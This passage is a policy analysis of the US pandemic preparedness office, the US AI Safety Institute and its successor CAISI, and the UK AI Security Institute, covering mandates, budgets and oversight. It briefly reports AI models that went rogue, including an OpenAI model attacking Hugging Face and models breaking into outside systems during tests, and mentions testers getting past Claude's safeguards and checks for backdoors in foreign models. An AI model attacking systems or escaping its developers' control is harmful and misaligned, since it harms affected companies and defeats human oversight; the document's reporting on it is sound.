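### What the office produced

The fullest list of the office's work comes from the same former leader, who had reason to present it favorably. The office led the domestic response to bird flu, Marburg virus and clade I mpox, a more dangerous strain of the virus behind the 2022 mpox outbreak. It promoted tests and treatments for these diseases and for respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. It also founded the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership with allied governments and companies to protect the supply of critical drugs.

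Some of these claims credit OPPR with work that other agencies carried out. Think Global Health, for example, credits it with expanding and replenishing the national stockpile. The office had no money to buy supplies, and ASPR maintains the stockpile. OPPR could have helped decide what the government bought and settle arguments among agencies, but other agencies paid for and placed the orders. It is hard to say how much of this they would have done without OPPR.

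OPPR mapped what the whole government was spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies, and where the gaps were. This work is easier to credit to a coordinating office, because a single agency has little reason to do it and limited access to other agencies' plans. According to OPPR's former leader, the exercise helped move research money towards bird flu.

The office also spent much of its time on a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Staff gave it to the NSC in 2025 as the office was emptying. One former official told NOTUS that the administration seemed to have consulted it since, but the official was not sure how closely anyone was following it. The Obama administration handed over its playbook in a similar way in 2017, but Trump's officials did not adopt it. When the staff who wrote a playbook leave, nobody has the job of updating it or reminding others that it exists.

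Former officials also credited OPPR with getting the government to finish its policies on biological threats. The best example of later delays in such work is the rules on risky research, which the White House science office still had not issued in July 2026.

The law also required written reports. The director had until 29 December 2023 to review the government's pandemic strategies for gaps, and until the end of June 2024 to report the findings to the president, the Senate health committee and the House energy and commerce committee. A public report on threats over the next five years was due within the office's first year. The former leader mentions none of these among the office's achievements, but the article is short, so the omission is weak evidence that the office did not deliver them.

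### What lapsed

The report to the two committees is due every two years, so the next one was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had been without staff for a year. The working group lost its chair, because the law assigns that role to a representative of OPPR. The body that plans emergency vaccines and drugs lost the director as co-chair, leaving the health secretary as its only chair. The president had nobody in the position that Congress had named as his principal adviser on pandemics.

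According to NOTUS, these lapses coincided with a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship, a parasite in lettuce that made thousands of people ill, and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Public health experts criticised the administration's responses as slow or inadequate. One former official said that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate alone and need somebody to settle disagreements between them.

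The criticism is plausible but does not show that OPPR's absence was the cause. Measles and contaminated food are routine work for the health agencies, which also lost staff and leaders during the same period. The former officials NOTUS quoted named no decision that stalled because the office was empty, apart from the overdue research rules.

### Sara Brenner

In early July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of the office. Brenner, a physician, had been the second-ranking official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until May, when she became a senior counsellor to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. She was OPPR's only staff member. Former officials told NOTUS that she was experienced and capable, but that one person could not run the office.

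Others objected to her record on vaccines, which are central to most pandemic plans. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that she told FDA officials in April 2025 to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine. The agency approved it the next month with restrictions and follow-up requirements of a kind it had not imposed before. The New Republic called her a vaccine sceptic and cited a 2025 memo she co-wrote, which found no clear evidence that Covid-19 vaccines did children more good than harm. One former official thought the White House had wanted someone it could trust in the job.

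The terms of her appointment matter as much as her views. A White House spokesperson said she was "on detail from HHS" to help with the outbreaks then under way, which meant HHS could call her back. Congress had designed the office to give direction to HHS and other departments, but its head was now an HHS employee and an adviser to the HHS secretary. The spokesperson also described her job as responding to current outbreaks, which is narrower than the job set out in the law, where most of the duties concern preparation.

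The loan lasted less than five months. On 30 November 2026 the administration named Brenner acting head of the FDA, which is part of HHS. KFF still listed her as OPPR's director in mid-November, but CBS News's report of the move did not mention OPPR or name a replacement. She may have kept the title, since the law does not stop a director from holding a second post, but running the FDA would leave her little time for it. If she gave it up and has no successor, the office is empty again.

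### The White House's reply

The White House denies that it abandoned the work and says the national security, homeland security and domestic policy councils now share it. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Congress cannot make a president listen to an adviser he does not want. The three councils bring together the officials who control the relevant departments, which OPPR never did. Congress also told OPPR's director not to duplicate other offices' work unnecessarily. If the councils do the job well, a separate office of 27 people would mainly add meetings.

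The budget figures weaken the case. For FY2026 the White House requested $16.8 million for the National Security Council and Homeland Security Council, which share an account, down from the $19 million Congress provided for FY2025. It expected their staff to fall from 83 to 69 full-time equivalents. Two of the three councils were therefore expected to do more work with fewer people. The Domestic Policy Council has no separate budget line, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gained staff.

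The reply also leaves out accountability. The councils already existed when Congress wrote the law, but Congress still created an office with a director, a place on two of the councils and a duty to report to two committees. That duty does not pass to the councils when the director's post is vacant. A member of Congress who asks who is responsible for pandemic planning gets the names of three groups whose chairs have many other concerns.

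### Who could enforce the law

The office's former leader argued in Think Global Health that the administration was legally required to maintain the office and was not doing so. That is a sensible reading of a law under which a director "shall" head the office, but it is harder to find someone who can act on it.

A court is the least likely place to get the president to staff OPPR, because leaving it empty injures nobody in the legal sense. A court saved the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, but that office gave grants, so people stood to lose money. OPPR gives no grants, and its borrowed staff had jobs to return to. A claimant would also face *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the law people normally use to challenge government decisions. Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide when the president should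 have appointed a director, because Congress set no deadline.

GAO, Congress's auditor, can investigate OPPR and publish its findings, as it has done for biodefence as a whole. Its strongest power is under the Impoundment Control Act, which lets it report a president who withholds funds that Congress has provided and go to court to have them released. That power does not apply here because Congress provided no funds for OPPR. GAO also tracks how long acting officials stay in posts that need Senate confirmation, but the OPPR director does not need to be confirmed.

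The remaining option is Congress, whose committees can hold hearings and ask for the missing report. The Senate health committee, which receives OPPR's reports, also votes on nominees for the main health agencies, so it can make its support for a nominee depend on the White House filling the office. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have more reason than the outgoing majority to press the White House to act.

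Congress could also rewrite the section. Requiring Senate confirmation of the director would give senators a say in each appointment, but it would not keep the post filled. The FDA's commissioner needs confirmation, and by the end of November 2026 the agency had gone more than six months without a permanent one, after the White House withdrew a nominee who lacked the votes. The FDA carried on under acting heads because it had its own staff and budget. Setting a minimum number of employees for OPPR and naming an official to act when the director's post is vacant would probably help more.

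The simplest remedy is to give the office its own budget line, which takes one sentence in a spending law. A president could still leave the money unspent, because the law that created the office makes hiring optional. But each later stopgap spending law would renew the amount, and GAO could ask about the money.

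## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor

No law establishes the US office that tests advanced AI models, but Congress has allotted money to it every year since FY2024. By contrast, Congress established the White House pandemic office by law but never gave it a budget. Since its founding in 2023, the AI office has had three names under two presidents, and its task has changed a good deal.

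### An institute by announcement

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI models. The order also required companies building the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later, as governments met in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The order itself had not set up the institute.

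NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies adopt voluntarily. It does not regulate AI, so the institute could not demand a model from a developer, delay a release or fine anyone. Like NASA's planetary defence office, the institute was set up by an internal decision that a later department head could reverse.

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, became director in February 2024. The institute brought more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium to help develop test methods. In August 2024 it signed agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to new models before and after public release.

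Testers typically give a model tasks such as finding flaws in software or answering specialist questions in biology, then compare its scores with those of earlier models. The US staff worked with the UK's institute to test an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both in late 2024. In the Claude tests, they got around the model's safeguards in most cases. The US institute had also published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers could keep people from misusing powerful models.

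These results depended on the companies' consent, because a developer could withdraw from its agreement and the institute's guidance had no legal force. But the reports gave the public an assessment of a commercial AI model by an organization other than its seller.

### The change of president

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order and ended the requirement for a biodefence directorate on the National Security Council staff. Revoking the order removed the companies' duty to report test results and the instructions behind much of NIST's work on AI. It did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had created separately.

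Kelly left in February. That month news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. The institute was little more than a year old, so most of its staff were probationary. It survived, but for several months its staff had no permanent director and did not know whether they would keep their jobs.

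In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The institute had no power to regulate or censor, so the complaint applies better to Biden's order, which did impose a duty on companies. Trump had revoked that order more than four months earlier.

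### The old task and the new one

The table compares what the Commerce Department and the institute set out in 2023 and 2024 with Lutnick's list.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance US innovation while keeping AI systems secure |
| American models | Test them under voluntary agreements | Test them under voluntary agreements |
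| Risks | Emerging risks and known harms, defined broadly | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess their abilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing where it came from | Not listed |
| Other governments | Develop common methods with similar institutes abroad | Guard against "burdensome" foreign rules and help secure US dominance of AI standards |

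Much of the institute's daily work could continue under CAISI, which stayed in NIST, kept voluntary testing as its main tool and still had to write guidelines for industry. The institute had already tested models for biological and hacking abilities, so those parts of Lutnick's list continued its earlier work.

The larger change is in the office's purpose. Lutnick's statement mentions safety only in the institute's old name. He made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing and told it to represent American interests against foreign regulation. The second duty gives CAISI a reason to play down findings that would help foreign regulators argue for stricter rules, though no published evidence shows that it has done so.

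Lutnick's 2025 list of risks for CAISI does not clearly cover American AI systems that act outside their own developers' control. He told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of US adversaries and did not mention such failures in American ones, although his examples of demonstrable risks are not exhaustive. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told a hearing the next day that the attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He evidently took the mission to cover such failures.

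In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended many further jobs for CAISI, including bringing AI experts into government and monitoring foreign competitors. These recommendations are not legally binding.

### A ceiling of $10 million

For FY2026, congressional negotiators allotted NIST "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI research and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $55 million is a minimum, but NIST could spend none of the $10 million and still comply.

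News reports often describe CAISI as receiving $10 million, leaving out the words "up to". The negotiators told agencies to follow their instructions and barred them from cutting listed programmes without the appropriations committees' approval, but this protects CAISI less because its funding has no minimum.

FedScoop puts CAISI's funding at $10 million in each of the three years from FY2024 to FY2026, with nothing added for inflation.

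According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a much larger CAISI, the center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan covered FY2025 and FY2026 together, so IFP puts the FY2026 budget at about $15 million. The loan predates the renaming and was meant for developing ways to test AI models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, which is a narrower purpose than CAISI's new task.

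The White House asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for FY2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The two NIST officials did not explain why the starting figure was $1 million above Congress's ceiling. IFP gives the request as $27 million, but NIST's own figure is more reliable.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's FY2026 allotment |
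| About $15 million | IFP's estimate of the FY2026 budget, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | Yearly amount that a House bill would authorize for FY2027–2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" CAISI |
| $28.0 million | President's request for FY2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" CAISI |
| Close to $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the yearly need |

IFP based its estimates on the staff and computing power needed for each task in Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the tests. The limited version could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little capacity to work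 with companies or foreign governments.

IFP campaigns for the policy that its conclusion supports. At a committee meeting in June 2026, Obernolte proposed authorizing $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment and said that nobody could yet know the right amount. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in private companies.

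The White House requested $28.0 million for CAISI while proposing to cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million in FY2026 to $729.2 million. If CAISI got the requested amount, the other laboratory programmes would lose about 16% of their funding. The House committee's bill gives the laboratories slightly less than the request, so an increase for CAISI would again come at other programmes' expense.

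Congress had not settled any of this by the beginning of December 2026. The centre depends on the same stopgap law as NASA, which keeps most spending near FY2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). This probably means a cut for CAISI, because the loan covered only the previous two years. Without the loan, IFP's $15 million figure falls to $10 million.

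Congress could write an exemption for the centre into the next stopgap. The White House has already sent Congress a list of exemptions it wants, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The article mentions only military items, but a defence trade paper may have left out civilian ones.

### How many people the money buys

In November 2026 the Associated Press called the centre tiny and reported departures, but gave no headcount (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). The budget implies a rough upper limit. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing or contractors, and $15 million pays for about 43. Employees on lower pay or on loan from other agencies would raise the number.

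In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who left within days. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has served as the centre's acting director while running an agency with a budget of more than $1 billion a year. The UK's institute has about eight times the centre's budget, according to the Associated Press.

### The order of 2 June and the end of published tests

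On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, described its main provisions in a letter to the White House. The order told the treasury secretary and the heads of two agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

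Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. The head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The commerce secretary is not among the three, although cybersecurity came first on the list of risks that Lutnick gave CAISI a year earlier.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Budd wrote on 26 June that CAISI reportedly had instructions to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

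There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and developers can train models to pass a test whose questions are public. The NSA has classified knowledge of foreign hacking that NIST lacks. Budd himself praised the agency's expertise and supported the administration's aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Budd objected that CAISI's work is useful because others can read it. Outside researchers build on published findings, and companies use them to choose products. He cited CAISI's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in September 2025 and May 2026. The evaluations compared Chinese models with American ones and reported security weaknesses that businesses could avoid. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to publish "to the extent possible".

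Budd defended CAISI as an aid to American companies and a public critic of Chinese ones, the job Lutnick gave it when it was renamed. That job won it a Republican defender, but the White House still restricted the office.

In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. But on 24 November the centre released a draft document, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system, for example in making a weapon. "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.

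The draft is evidence that the office still does technical work and can publish some of it. But it offers guidance on how to run a test, whereas the published DeepSeek evaluations gave buyers test results on named models.

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test whether they behave safely. Earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can make a serious mistake while booking the right flight, and an evaluator can find that mistake only by examining every step.

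### White House managers

Control of the centre had begun to move before the June order. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary, dated 12 October 2026, of a report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce Department official told the site that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly with him. That would be around April, the month of the short-lived director. Budd had also addressed his letter to Kratsios and Cairncross.

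By October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The Associated Press later reported, citing two former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts suggest a shift towards the White House, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that the three officials have moved.

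An informal arrangement leaves the centre officially part of NIST, which matters because the FY2026 funding agreement restricts agencies' freedom to reorganise their activities. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell who is responsible. If a test result never appears, a congressional committee could ask the acting director, Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross, and each could refer the committee to another.

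At about the same time, the office got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general web page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The new name came without a published list of tasks like the one Lutnick issued in 2025, so this renaming looks mostly like a change of vocabulary.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.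 The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

### Who owns the risk

The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating office. Trump described its purpose as ensuring that America continues to lead the world in the technology, which is different from planning for the technology's failures. The June order assigns three agencies to measure one hazard, the hacking ability of advanced models. The centre in NIST has the widest list of dangers to test for but the least authority. According to the published descriptions, none of these bodies is required to prepare a plan for a serious AI accident and held accountable if it fails to do so.

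The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. For the companies, the administration relies on a voluntary September 2026 accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors. It has not said how it will check that they do.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out why and advise Congress. Legislators would have less need to do this themselves if an executive agency clearly had that job.

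Critics of the move towards the White House worry most about independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy for the public. Others fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

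Supporters reply that an office nearer the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House did request more than double the centre's budget, though before most of these changes. But the two pandemic offices were inside the White House, and neither stayed staffed when the president lost interest. The critics' fear of altered findings is harder to assess, because outsiders can't check for changes when nothing is published.

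From June 2025 to the spring of 2026, the office is still best described as having survived with a changed task. It kept its home and basic method and published substantial evaluations, and its new emphasis on China was a policy choice that a new government is entitled to make. Since then, more than its task has changed. The office cannot publish its main results, has no permanent director and reports informally to other officials, so it has lost much of its ability to act as a separate institution, even though no vote has cut its budget.

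### What the companies want

Lutnick's statement described a centre meant to be useful to industry, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a letter asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre (ARI 2026). The 26 signatories included the business software company Workday, the Software & Information Industry Association, universities and AI safety groups. None of the largest AI developers signed in its own name.

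Companies have good reasons to support an official tester that cannot punish them. A government evaluation makes a product easier to sell, especially to federal agencies, and gives a developer access to weapons expertise it may lack. A single federal centre could also strengthen the case against separate state rules. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a framework that would write the centre into law and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

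This support probably helped the office survive 2025, when the administration had to decide what to do with an institute whose name and origin it disliked. The evidence is indirect. Lutnick justified the new centre largely by its service to industry, but he also cited national security and foreign competitors. The office's low cost, $10 million a year, may also have helped.

Industry's interest has limits. It did not prevent the halt in publication, and a developer may not mind if unfavourable results about its own models stay private. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted independent evaluation firms, but companies can restrict those firms' access or choose not to use them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testers if companies build or hire their own. For now, the best argument for keeping the centre in that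 role is that no AI company pays it.

### The bill to codify the centre

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for Obernolte's bill to codify the centre and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, less than the White House had requested for FY2027. It would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but again withdrew his amendment because he did not know the right number.

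Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher sum but wanted to avoid endangering the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. So money is not the main disagreement between the parties on the committee.

Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The wider framework is already changing, with Democrats about to take over. In November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, which she sponsored with Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may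 go ahead without him.

Codifying the centre would stop a commerce secretary from closing it, though nobody in the administration has proposed doing so. Codification alone would not bring back the published evaluations or settle whether the centre's director answers to NIST or the White House. Congress would have to write those points into the law and set a minimum budget instead of authorising funding "up to" a given amount.

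## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, began much like its US counterpart. Ministers set it up inside an existing department without passing a law, and developers agreed to let it test their models. It has since survived a change of governing party and the abolition of the ministry that housed it, without the legal status that ministers once promised it, and it still publishes its findings.

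### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are large AI systems that developers can adapt to many uses, and the taskforce was meant to help Britain build and adopt them as well as make them safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was concentrating on the dangers of the most advanced models.

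The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. The institute would test models, do research and advise ministers. It had no power to regulate, and other officials took over promoting British AI.

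### Dropping "safety"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory.

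Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told members that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. His account of the past was not entirely right, because the government's 2023 plan for the institute had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms it would examine, though the team never became known for that work.

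Critics thought the change went further than Kyle admitted. AI Now (2025), a New York research institute that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the defence partnership. It thought the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where it believes the technology's vulnerability to hacking creates new dangers. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a move from preventing harm to defending against attackers. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed to the loss of the wider meaning of "safety", which also covers misinformation and the effects of AI on society.

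The institute's later work is a partial answer to this criticism. The research areas it lists include hacking and safeguards, but also whether AI systems behave as intended, how they might manipulate people, and how society can adapt to them. It also published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a topic that is hard to class as cybersecurity. The renaming therefore did not reduce the institute to a cyber unit, but it did formally exclude bias and free speech from its work and bring it closer to the police and the armed forces.

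The British and American renamings came four months apart and look alike, but the two bodies were given different tasks. Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to understanding that danger. He also promised that it would test models wherever they came from. When Lutnick listed the US centre's tasks that June, he treated hidden malicious behaviour as a problem of foreign models.

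### A flat budget that shrinks

The institute's published funding plan runs to March 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, gave it £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced £240 million more in her Spending Review, and that October DSIT (2025) divided it into £60 million a year for four years. Some reports compare this four-year total with the US centre's funding for a single year, £10 million.

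DSIT explained in footnotes that the institute's figures are rounded plans and reflect "planned activity to maintain current operations", so officials did not plan for growth. It also warned that the figures were only a guide and might not match actual spending, because it intended to move money between years and away from underperforming programmes. The plan therefore did not guarantee the institute £60 million in any particular year.

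The cut was unusual for the department. Its total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, would rise from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine bodies and programmes in the table, only the institute's budget and Britain's contributions to European Union programmes would be lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, even before adjusting for inflation.

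The first cut, from £66 million to £60 million, is 9%. Inflation then reduces what the £60 million can buy. The plan appears to rest on an inflation forecast of about 2% a year, because the Campaign for Science and Engineering calculated in *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that the country's main research funder, whose budget rises by about 2% a year towards the end of the period, would have a broadly flat budget in real terms. The table applies 2% inflation each year to the institute's budget, in millions of pounds.

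| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025/26 prices | Needed to match 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 71.4 |

Inflation would reduce the value of the £60 million by 7.6% by 2029/30. Together with the first cut, this would leave the institute with 16% less purchasing power than in 2025/26. Over the four years, it would receive about £37 million less than it needed to maintain its 2025/26 purchasing power. At 3% inflation, the loss from rising prices would be 11% and the total loss 19%. Specialist salaries and computing costs may not follow general inflation, so the institute's own costs could rise faster or slower.

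### Another £120 million

The government changed the plan after a year. In the October 2026 Budget, the new chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This equals half the four-year settlement. If the Treasury spreads it evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, which in 2029/30 would be worth about 40% more after inflation than the £66 million of 2025/26. Funding would still rise under a different spread, though the yearly figures would change.

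Events explain the timing of the funding package better than anything the institute did. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems during tests that summer. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the package two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The PHP emergency came too late to have influenced the amount, but the earlier break-ins could have.

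The trade association techUK had also asked for more funding for the institute in its submission to the Treasury, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the award as a win.

The same Budget divided AI security among several bodies, with £165 million for an AI biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. The institute has worked on both subjects. Britain will therefore have separate bodies for measuring how dangerous a model is and for dealing with one that escapes control. Whether either is accountable for planning for a serious AI failure will depend on its instructions, not just its funding.

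### Why Labour kept it

The best test of the institute's durability came in July 2024, when Labour, which had not created it, took office. The new government could have closed it with an internal decision. The institute's four-year settlement came eleven months after the election, so money promised years ahead, the usual explanation for its survival, cannot be the reason. Conservative ministers had said in 2023 that they would maintain its funding for the rest of the decade, but that promise did not bind Labour. Within weeks of taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that the Conservatives had never set the money aside.

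The institute was much cheaper than the supercomputer, and the two parties agreed that Britain needed it. Labour objected that companies' cooperation with it was voluntary. According to the technology news site eWeek, Kyle told executives of the large technology companies shortly after taking office that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which does public work at some distance from ministers. Labour had little reason to close an institute it planned to strengthen. In the United States, by contrast, Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, and the American institute was closely linked with that order.

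The two countries also staff such offices differently. A new British government brings in ministers and a small number of political advisers, while civil servants stay in their posts. The US institute lost its director within weeks of the inauguration, and its mostly new staff could easily have lost their jobs. British officials faced no comparable turnover after the 2024 change of government.

Pay is a good explanation for the institute's quality but a weaker one for its survival. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, with an allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. That is far below what the largest AI companies pay but more than most British officials earn. It probably helped the institute build a team that ministers would have been sorry to lose, but it would not have persuaded a hostile minister to keep funding one.

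The security services valued the institute too, but most of the public evidence dates from after the election. In late 2024 the institute joined a new laboratory for AI security research whose partners included the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Defence Ministry's scientists, as Sims reported in Security Matters magazine. The renaming strengthened those ties three months later. The ties help to explain the settlement of June 2025, when Kyle championed the institute and its department had plenty to spend. A specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review* called DSIT arguably the review's biggest winner, with average growth of 7.4% a year.

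Industry's interest in the institute is easier to document. The government announced the renaming alongside an agreement with Anthropic, whose chief executive promised to keep working with the institute. In February 2026 OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the institute's fund for research into making AI behave as intended, and Microsoft also contributed. The fund then held more than £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The grants go to outside researchers, so OpenAI is not paying the people who test its models. But the institute now raises money from a company whose products it judges, and it could lose that support in a dispute.

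Cross-party agreement and a permanent civil service are therefore the explanations that best fit the events of July 2024. Support from the security services and industry fits the later decisions, especially the 2026 increase. With only one change of party as evidence, it isn't possible to say whether the institute would have survived a new government that disliked it.

### A ministry abolished around it

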